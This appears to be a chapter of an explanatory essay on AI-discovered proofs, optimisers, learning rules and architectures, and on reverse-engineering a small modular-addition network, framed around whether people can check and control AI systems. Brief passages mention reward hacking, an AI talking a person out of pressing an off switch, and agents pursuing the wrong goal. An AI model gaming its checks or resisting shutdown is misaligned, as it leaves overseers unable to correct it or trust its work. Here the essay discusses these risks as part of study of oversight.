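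Others had already begun to rewrite the proof. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, give a readable account of the first half of the construction and claim no original contribution. They build a flow that keeps roughly the same shape as it shrinks and almost solves the equations, but leaves an error. They also add a simpler model that makes the innermost part of the flow easier to understand. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), which followed in November, covers the second half, where rapidly oscillating pulses cancel the main part of the error. The explanation took people about two months, compared with four or five days for the search and the formal check. They could write it because the whole proof was available for anyone to study.

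### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which the public can buy.

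*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed OpenAI's release within days. OpenAI claimed complete solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the claims. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported 42 per cent, so for more than half of the results readers had only the written argument.

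The most striking result with a Lean proof concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the function's nontrivial zeros lie on the middle line of a strip that runs from 0 to 1. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a sliver at each edge, which narrows further up the strip. The claimed result from OpenAI's model would rule out zeros in the parts of the strip to the right of 7/8 and, by symmetry, to the left of 1/8, which together make up a quarter of the strip.

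The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's shared library. Leech and colleagues conclude that there is little room for rigging, and they point to a separate repository where someone has replicated the check. A specialist can read nine lines in a few minutes, so this is about as good a check as people can make of a proof they don't understand. Other mathematicians have already started to build on the result.

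The model's answer to another famous question has much less support. The answer is that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and an error in either could invalidate it. Both results were still unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

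Errors did spread in this way elsewhere in the release. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in the first and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, thezvi notes. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 are about 2 per cent of the manuscripts, but the true share with errors is probably higher, since so few people had read them.

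Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs that Lean has not checked. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems. Knowing how often it fails, and how often it fails without detecting the error, would help readers decide how far to trust an argument they cannot check.

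Some specialists could not follow the manuscripts at all. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his own favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

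Later in October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists rely on has a firm mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and outsiders can't check or explain it because the company has not released it. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before the company releases it.

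### Requirements that nobody can write down exactly

A mathematician can use the zeta result without trusting the model that found it, as long as she trusts Lean's kernel and reads a short statement. As with NASA's antenna, she can rely on the result without understanding it. The same approach could work far beyond mathematics. A programmer can state exactly that a routine must sort every list correctly, or that a program must never write to a file outside a certain folder. An AI system could supply the program with a Lean proof that it meets the requirement. The programmer could then use the program safely for that purpose without knowing how the AI works.

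In these cases the AI produces a finished algorithm or proof, and people check it before they use it. Someone who lets an AI system run a business or carry out research relies on how the system behaves from day to day. People have no exact way to state most of what they want from that behaviour.

An exact requirement for honesty, for example, would have to define what the system believes and what each listener will conclude from its words, because people can mislead each other with true sentences. A rule against helping anyone build a bomb would have to account for the intent of the person asking, because the same facts about fertiliser are useful to a farmer and to a bomber. "Do what the user means" refers to wishes that the user may not have worked out yet. To prove that a system will never cause serious harm, someone would need equations for the economy, politics and how people react that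 are as reliable as the algebra behind Strassen's algorithm.

Mathematicians define their terms more carefully than almost anyone, but even they can't be sure a machine will translate their ordinary language correctly. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Their result rules out a fully automatic method that always works, but it concerns the worst case, and people can still compare a particular statement with its translation, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

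Developers therefore replace the requirements they can't write down with stand-ins, such as a set of test questions or ratings by people or another model. Training can then lead to reward hacking, much as AlphaEvolve exploited its checkers. Mathematicians can fix a flawed checker once they notice the flaw, because they know exactly what the checker was supposed to test.

Some requirements can be stated formally only in part. An engineer might prove that a system always stops within a second of someone pressing the off switch. But she has no formal way to state that the system must not talk that person out of pressing it.

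## Learning rules and network architectures found by search

A training method is harder to check than a proof, which only needs checking once. The method's worth depends on the systems that people will later make with it, many of which do not exist yet. Researchers have used search to find parts of training methods, including a network's architecture (how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect) and the learning rule, which determines how the weights change after each batch of data or experience. If search supplied these parts as well as the weights, people might understand neither an AI system's weights nor the method that produced them.

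### Early searches for architectures

Experts usually design architectures by slow trial and error, and neural architecture search tries to automate this work. The first searches trained every candidate network to completion, which took thousands of days of processor time. Later searches reduced the computation by stopping weak candidates early or by letting all candidates share one set of weights.

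In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested how much sophisticated search methods improved on random search. They compared published results with those of a random search that stopped training the less promising candidates early. On a standard image test, the network found by random search got 2.85 per cent of the images wrong, against 2.89 per cent for ENAS, a leading search method. The two also performed almost equally well on a test of predicting text. DARTS, another leading method, did better than this random search, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

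Random search can do so well because people have already done much of the design. In the text task, the search only had to fill in a small block with eight steps, choosing from a short list of functions that experts knew to be useful, which excluded most bad networks from the start. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent papers that introduced new search methods, and found that none supplied all the code and settings needed to reproduce its results exactly.

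### Lion, an optimiser in three lines

An optimiser is the part of a learning rule that turns the slope of the error into a change in each weight. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a better optimiser than AdamW, the standard at the time. AdamW adds running averages of past slopes and of their squares to plain gradient descent.

Chen and colleagues searched over short programs for training neural networks, which could combine 45 mathematical functions in any number of lines. They scored each program by how well a small network performed after training with it. The search started with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. At each step it picked two programs at random, copied the one with the better score, and added, deleted or altered a line in the copy. The copy then replaced the oldest program in the population.

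Random search failed here. Chen and colleagues tried more than 2 million random programs, and the best was much worse than AdamW. Nobody had narrowed the search space to sensible candidates, so good programs were extremely rare.

The search led to an optimiser called Lion, which changes each weight as follows:

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
new w = w − η × (sign(c) + λw)
new m = β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here w is the weight, g is the current slope of the error and m is a running average of past slopes. The first line mixes the average with the current slope, and β₁ is normally 0.9, so the current slope counts for a tenth. In the second line, sign(c) is 1 if c is positive and −1 if c is negative. Lion therefore moves every weight by the same step, η, however steep the slope is. The term λw also pulls each weight slightly towards zero, which stops weights from growing too large. The third line updates the average,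 and β₂ is normally 0.99, so the current slope counts for only a hundredth.

Suppose w is 0.5, g is 0.2, m is −0.01, η is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1. Then c is −0.009 + 0.02 = 0.011, which is positive, so the weight falls by 0.0001 × (1 + 0.05) to 0.499895. The average moves to −0.0099 + 0.002 = −0.0079. The current slope determined the direction of this step, but the average is still negative.

The evolved program was much messier than this. About 70 per cent of the lines in such programs had no effect on the output, and a computer could delete them automatically. What remained of the winning program still contained an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine. Chen and colleagues found that nothing used the result of the hyperbolic cosine, and that removing the arcsine did no harm. The program also divided a number by the square root of its own square, which is a roundabout way of taking its sign. Finally,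 it updated its running average in two lines, with constants close to 0.9 and 1.1. A little algebra combines them:

1.1 × (0.9m + 0.1g) − 0.1g = 0.99m + 0.01g

This is the third line of Lion. A student can therefore follow a product of search, provided that it is a program and someone has tidied it up.

The reason Lion works so well is less clear. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring the size of the slope adds noise, which helps the network cope with new data. In one comparison, an image network trained with Lion made more errors on its training images than one trained with AdamW, but was about two percentage points more accurate on new images. People had already designed optimisers that use only the sign of the slope, though with a different running average. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also produced sign-based updates.

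Chen and colleagues had more trouble predicting which programs would work on large networks. Each test during the search took less than 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. Some programs kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on tasks about 500 times larger. This happened early in half of the 50 searches they examined. They therefore tested promising programs on a series of larger tasks and dropped those that did no better than the standard optimiser.

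Lion cut the computation needed to train some image models to as little as a fifth. Models trained with Lion on a very large collection of text predicted text no better than those trained with Adafactor, a standard optimiser, but did slightly better on average on later tests. Google uses Lion to train a model for its search advertising.

### A learning rule that is itself a network

Chen and colleagues searched over programs partly because people can read them. A group at Google DeepMind gave up that advantage to search a wider range of rules. Oh, Hessel and colleagues asked in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) whether a search could find alternatives to basic concepts of reinforcement learning, such as the value function, which estimates how much reward an agent can expect from a situation. Five years later the group published a much stronger system, DiscoRL, in Nature.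 Its learning rule is a neural network, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) call the meta-network in *disco rl*.

The search has two nested loops. In the inner loop, agents play games and the meta-network determines how their weights change. In the outer loop, gradient descent changes the meta-network so that the agents learn better.

*Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a blogger's summary of the Nature article, describes what an agent outputs at each moment. One output is a policy, π, which gives a probability for each possible action. The others are two sets of numbers, y and z, with no assigned meaning. The y numbers depend on the situation, and the z numbers depend on both the situation and the action being considered.

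The meta-network takes in a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs, its rewards and any signal that the game has ended. It processes the stretch backwards, so that later events can influence how the agent learns from earlier ones. It then outputs a target for the policy and for each set of numbers. Gradient descent changes the agent's weights to reduce this error:

error = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + extra terms

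The symbols with hats are the targets, and D measures how far the agent's output is from its target. The extra terms train two more outputs whose meanings people chose, including an estimate of each action's value. Suppose an agent gives "left" and "right" a probability of 50 per cent each, goes left and soon gets a reward. The meta-network might set a target of 70 per cent for "left", and the agent's weights would then change to bring its policy closer to that target.

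At first the meta-network's weights are random, so its targets are useless. To improve them, the outer loop calculates how a small change to the meta-network would affect the agents' performance after they have learned from it. Suppose a toy agent has a single weight, which starts at 0, and its performance is −(weight − 3)², which is highest when the weight is 3. If the learning rule adds 6η to the weight and η is 0.1, the weight becomes 0.6. A small increase in η would raise the weight by 6 times as much, and performance would rise by 4.8 times the rise in the weight, so performance would rise by 28.8 times the increase in η. Because this number is positive, the outer loop increases η. It stops at 0.5, where a single update takes the weight to 3. DiscoRL does the same calculation for all the meta-network's weights, over a series of updates and many agents at once.

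### How the discovered rule performed

Oh and colleagues first ran the search on 57 Atari video games. According to *Paper Notes*, the search used 128 agents and 1,024 processor cores for 64 hours, and the resulting rule, Disco57, beat all published hand-designed rules on those games. Finding the best rule took about 600 million steps of play per game, roughly as many as three ordinary experiments would use.

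Disco57 also worked on games not used in the search. It beat published methods on ProcGen, a collection of games with varied levels. In NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, it reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition without the hand-made subtasks that people often add to help agents learn.

The group then added ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional environments to the search, which produced a second rule, Disco103. This rule did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks in the article's main comparison. Agents that learned with it reached human level in Crafter, a survival game that neither search had used. Both rules could train agents with far more weights and data than those in the search. But the tests were all games or game-like tasks with a fixed list of actions, so they don't show how either rule would work on a robot, let alone a language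 model.

### What people could explain about it

Oh and colleagues examined the numbers whose meaning they had left open. Many of them rose sharply just before important events, such as large rewards. They also contained information about how uncertain the agent's future choices would be, and they depended on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value estimate did. Changing the agent's later predictions changed the targets for its earlier ones. The search had therefore found a form of bootstrapping, a standard reinforcement learning technique in which an agent uses a newer estimate to correct an older one.

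This analysis covered Disco57. The stronger Disco103 also has a memory that persists from one update to the next, and Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, calls its internal machinery an "uninspected black box". Luo changed that memory in several ways while agents learned simple games. In Catch, where the player moves a paddle to catch a falling object, agents learned well even when every reward was a thousand times smaller or larger than usual. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, they could still learn with the larger rewards but not with the smaller ones. The memory therefore helps agents learn from very small rewards in Catch. In a version of Breakout, however, resetting it did not narrow the range of rewards with which agents could learn.

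Luo also compared how quickly agents recovered when he reversed the controls in Catch. Disco103 seemed to adapt much better than DQN, an older rule designed by people, but the advantage came from the set-up, which gave the two agents different-sized stores of past experience. When Luo made the stores equal, DQN did slightly better.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) finds that Disco103 and MAPPO, a hand-designed rule for groups of agents, respond differently when agents must cooperate with a partner that adapts. The difference remained after 432 runs with other settings, so the paper attributes it to the rule itself. Researchers found the difference by testing the finished rule, and nothing in the analysis of Disco57 had predicted it.

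### AI agents that design architectures

Language models can now propose new architectures as well as test them. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a group of AI agents that write code for an architecture, train it, analyse the result and try again, in a loop much like AlphaEvolve's. The agents worked on linear attention, an alternative to the transformer's standard method. A standard transformer compares every word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the computation.

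ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on small networks. The agents' designs had to beat DeltaNet, a human-designed linear attention network, and 1,350 of them did. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at a larger size and called 105 of them state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion weights and compared them with DeltaNet and with Mamba2, the strongest human-designed competitor.

| Architecture | Average on tests used during the search | Average on new tests | Overall average |
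|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best of the five from ASI-Arch | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Weakest of the five from ASI-Arch | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

The best design scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet overall, nearly three times Mamba2's gain. But most of that gain came from tests used during the search, and on new tests the design scored only 0.25 points higher. Differences this small may be partly luck, especially since Xu and colleagues picked the winners from more than a thousand candidates. All five designs needed 42 to 99 per cent more memory than DeltaNet and trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly.

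There is better evidence that the agents found some generally useful ideas. Xu and colleagues had them turn their findings into design rules and apply the rules to three other types of network. All three improved, one by about two points. Xu and colleagues also repeated a shorter version of the search twice and saw similar progress each time. These repeats were not an independent check, and *ASI-Evolve* (2026) is not one either, since it reports an architecture search with the same 1,773 rounds and 105 successes.

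Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, tested the general approach with more controls. One AI agent could change a small network's architecture and its training settings, such as the step size, while a second could change only the settings. On English text, the changes to the architecture accounted for 81 per cent of the improvement. On strings of characters that describe molecules, the agent limited to settings did better. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) finds that changing the architecture helped far more than tuning the training settings on five of six tasks. The agents therefore do more than tune settings, at least on small networks and some kinds of data.

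### What people can check in a training method

Researchers can't test a learning rule on every system that people will train with it. They can only train some systems and see how well these do, as Oh and colleagues did with games left out of the search. Such tests are weaker evidence than a proof, as the failures that Chen and colleagues saw on larger tasks show. They are also weaker than the test-chamber measurements of NASA's antenna, because engineers could measure it at the angles where the satellites would use it.

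People can check some narrower requirements directly. A network that predicts the next word must not have access to that word, or it could score very well by copying it. ASI-Arch discarded networks with suspiciously low errors. In later tests, it changed words further along in a text and checked whether the network's activity at earlier words changed too. This catches one known way of cheating, but people can only design such a check for a cheat they have already thought of.

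We also can't tell from a good score what goals the trained agents have. DiscoRL's outer loop favours rules that produce agents with high rewards. If every door were red, a rule that tended to produce agents that aimed for red things instead of doors, like the maze runner, would score just as well. There is no evidence that Disco103 has such a bias, but the tests on unseen games were not designed to find one.

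Making every learning rule as readable as Lion would help only a little, because people can't learn from reading a rule what a network trained with it will have learned. They can learn how the rule itself behaves. Anyone who reads Lion's three lines can see that multiplying the error by a thousand would leave sign(c) unchanged, whereas Luo had to run experiments to find out how Disco103 handles rewards of different sizes.

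### How much people still design

The first premise of the control argument is that frontier capability will keep coming from general methods that scale with computation. A stronger version would add that search will also find those methods. Sutton's advice to build in only methods that can discover things gives this version some support, and Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms in future.

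The published training recipes of 2026 still consist mostly of parts that people designed. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models routinely introduce new architectural ideas. Many recent models are hybrids. Qwen3.5, for instance, has three layers of linear attention for every layer of standard attention. People designed both the transformer, in 2017, and Gated DeltaNet, the type of linear attention that Qwen3.5 uses.

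Wang and colleagues trained their own reference models with a combination of two human-designed optimisers, AdamW and the newer Muon, rather than with Lion. People also designed PPO and GRPO, the learning rules that Luo names for training language models by reinforcement. Disco103 may beat PPO at Atari, but its published successes are in games.

Search does play a routine part in setting the numbers in a recipe. In the *ArchSpace* project, researchers train small models of different sizes with many combinations of step size and batch size, the amount of data used for each update. They then fit a formula that predicts the error, L, from the amount of computation, C:

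L = L∞ + αC^(−γ)

L∞ is the error that would remain however much computation they used, and α and γ describe how quickly the error above L∞ shrinks. If γ were 0.1, ten times as much computation would remove about a fifth of the error above L∞. A more detailed version of the formula, which also covers the settings, matched the measured errors of the small models to within about 0.3 per cent on average. Developers can use such formulas to estimate how well a new architecture will predict text before they pay for a large training run, but they can't use them to estimate how the finished model will behave.

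Search also seems to be moving beyond numbers. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a search by AI agents that led to Context-First DeltaNet, a network that adds a second, simpler memory to an existing design. The simple memory learns first, and the main memory then learns the remaining error. The paper reports that this network outperformed three strong existing designs and remained effective at about 1.3 billion weights. People can explain the change in two sentences, as they can many improvements by human researchers.

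The AI agents also borrow heavily from people. Xu and colleagues gave theirs a library of ideas from about 100 research papers. A language model that traced the origins of the ideas in the 105 best designs attributed 49 per cent to that library, 45 per cent to the agents' earlier experiments and under 7 per cent to original invention. Wijaya's agent arrived at two techniques already common in language models. Nobody had prompted it to use them, but its training data very probably included them.

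Training environments are harder to assess. People made the Atari games and chose which environments DiscoRL would learn from, and a more varied set led to a better rule. *GREMLIN* (2026) follows the same procedure on a smaller scale but uses generated games. If such methods worked for language models, developers would have less control over what their systems learn from, but results from small games are weak evidence that they would work.

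Wang and colleagues complain that companies rarely publish which ideas they tried, which they abandoned and why. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the ideas in the newest models came from AI agents. The public evidence suggests that the bolder version of the premise is not yet true.

The control argument doesn't depend on search finding the learning rule or architecture, because networks trained by methods that people designed are still hard to understand. As long as people choose the learning rule and architecture, or at least the score that a search uses to choose them, they can select for other qualities besides performance. A third of ASI-Arch's score came from a language model's ratings of qualities such as simplicity and elegance. Developers could give a similar weight to how easily people can inspect the trained network, if they had a good way to measure it and would accept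 some loss of performance.

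## A small network whose learned method was worked out in full

Nobody has a good general measure of how easily people can inspect a trained network, but researchers have studied a few very small ones in detail to see how much they could work out. The best-known of these networks adds two numbers. Gradient descent found a method of addition that nobody had chosen, and Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, recovered it from the weights.

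### The late jump

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used 113 in place of 12, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained a one-layer transformer with roughly 227,000 weights on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. They also used weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, as the term λw does in Lion.

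The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not seen, so it had only memorised answers. Its test results hardly changed for thousands of passes through the training data. Then, after about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on those unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking.

### Adding on a circle

The network first turns each number into a point on a circle with 113 evenly spaced places. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Each number lies k places on from the one before, so consecutive numbers are neighbours when k = 1 and 14 places apart when k = 14. The network stores the point as its coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa).

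Adding a and b then means adding their angles, which takes two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A third identity gives each candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the c that equals a + b after wrapping round gets the highest score.

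You can do the same calculation by hand with 7 in place of 113. Take a = 3 and b = 5, which add up to 8, or 1 after wrapping. With k = 1, neighboring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 is at 154 degrees, with coordinates (−0.901, 0.434), and 5 is at 257 degrees, with coordinates (−0.223, −0.975). The first identity gives 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and the second gives −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78. The point (0.62, 0.78) is at 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. The table shows every candidate's score at this frequency and at the other two distinct frequencies for a circle of seven.

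| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

The score peaks at c = 1 in every column, but its lead over the other values is much larger in the total. The larger lead matters more with 113 numbers, where a single frequency would give some wrong answer a score of 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2. Other wrong answers come closer, but none can reach 5.

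### Removing frequencies

Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network's activity rose and fell in regular waves as they varied a and b. That suggested the circle method, but they had to change the network to confirm it. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores sharply increased the error, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. When they deleted everything except the five, the error fell by 70 per cent.

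They also intervened at a different point, the network's last step, which reads the answer from 512 neurons almost entirely through ten combinations of their activity, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. With those ten removed, the error was 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by rating all 113 answers equally likely. They then described each of 433 neurons with a short formula in sines and cosines. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the error by 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged. This is much better evidence than a probe can provide, though such formulas fit the other 79 neurons less well.

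Once they had the frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much earlier versions of the network had relied on them. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the circle method, while its results on unseen pairs stayed poor. Then weight decay removed the memorised answers, which needed larger weights, and the results on unseen pairs improved sharply. Anyone who watched only those results would have missed the change until it was nearly complete.

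That slightly supports the premise that testing cannot replace understanding. But the measurement depended on knowing which frequencies the finished network would use, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

### Other methods for the same sum

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some networks used Nanda's method, which the researchers named the Clock. Others used a method that nobody had described before, the Pizza.

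A Pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points to find their midpoint. In the example with 7, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 206 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 411 degrees, or 51 after subtracting a full turn, which is again the place of 1. The Clock has to multiply coordinates together, whereas the Pizza can roughly double a direction using only absolute values, which are easy for a network's neurons to compute.

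The Pizza's scores are those of the Clock multiplied by an extra factor:

score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 3 and 5 the factor is 0.62, so the right answer scores 0.62 and the next-highest answers score 0.39. For 0 and 3, which lie almost opposite each other, the factor is only 0.22. Points that are exactly opposite average to the centre of the circle, which has no direction. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ.

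Zhong and colleagues could therefore predict where a Pizza network would fail if they left it only one circle. Its accuracy dropped to 32.8 per cent overall, and to zero at particular distances between a and b. With three circles, accuracy recovered to 91.4 per cent, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

The method a network learned depended on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues added an adjustable setting that ranged from fixed attention, which treats all the inputs alike, to ordinary learned attention. Networks with low settings learned the Pizza, and those with high settings learned the Clock. The change between the two was sharp, and it came at a higher setting in wider networks. Networks on both sides of the change got every test sum right.

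Many networks fitted neither description. Among the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, 34 per cent arranged the numbers in circles, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Zhong and colleagues set a strict threshold for a circle, so some of the other networks may have come close to one. But some arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues do not explain how those networks work.

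McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use this way. Instead, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in all the groups.

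They also proved how many frequencies such a method needs. If a network picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a lead of a tenth of the top score, and six are enough for a 90 per cent chance. Nanda's network had five. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in transformers and simpler networks of several depths grew with the logarithm of n, as the theorem suggests.

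An earlier attempt at a universal account had failed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda's explanation to other operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, another team then found that networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions used a different method.

A wrong explanation can fit quite well. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the waves of the Clock account for 81 per cent of the variation in the scores of an artificial Pizza. Telling the two apart requires a test designed for that purpose, such as checking whether the scores depend on the distance between a and b. By that test, all the networks in the study were Clocks, whichever learning rule had trained them.

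### From an explanation to a proof

Anyone can check an adding network by trying all 12,769 pairs. When a network has too many possible inputs to try, an explanation of how it works could replace some of that testing. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

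These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as they would give a number smaller by 1, and then copy whatever they attend to. Given 40, 38, 12 and 5, a network attends about 12 times as much to 40 as to 38 and hardly at all to the others, so it outputs 40.

Gross and colleagues turned parts of this explanation into proofs that a network is right on at least a certain share of all inputs. One proof used the fact that if a network is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences built from the same numbers. Shorter proofs relied on the whole explanation.

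| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Try only the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the shorter proofs guarantee less of that accuracy. An explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to assume that these do as much damage as possible. If ten stacked boards are each up to a millimetre too thick, the stack will probably be only a few millimetres too high, but the best guarantee is that it will be at most ten millimetres too high. In a network, such errors multiply as well as add. When Gross and colleagues simplified three connected parts of a network separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof could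 not guarantee any accuracy.

The researchers suspect that there is often no short reason why the errors stay small. If so, the problem will get worse in networks with many layers. Theirs had only one. They also found that, among proofs of similar length, those based on explanations closer to what the network really computed could guarantee higher accuracy. Proofs can therefore be used to grade explanations, and a wrong explanation is less likely to score well on this test than on a measure of fit.

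As with Lean proofs, all of this needs an exact statement of what the network should do. "Pick the largest number" is one.

### Explanatory optimism

People who study the insides of networks hope that what worked for addition will work elsewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state this hope as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It is roughly that people, given plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as external memory, can understand the methods of networks that use real regularities in their data to do well on new cases. The strong form covers everything important to the network's behaviour, and the weak form covers most of it.

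The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect what a network does but can't be translated into terms people can grasp. An unfamiliar concept need not be alien, since people can learn new ones, as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that the principle is true. They also restrict it to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for others to define, so nobody can yet say exactly what would refute it.

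The adding network is good evidence that products of gradient descent are not inherently beyond understanding. People specified the sums, the layout of the network and the learning rule. The search found the circle method, and Nanda and colleagues explained it well enough to predict what would happen if they removed a part. This network, at least, was tidier than the mess of lucky accidents that Soares guessed would be inside a language model.

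Modular addition was a favourable test, though, because it repeats by definition and mathematicians have long used waves to describe anything that repeats. Nanda and colleagues could recognise the identities in the weights because they already knew them. The network also had only one task, and weight decay had removed most of the memorised answers.

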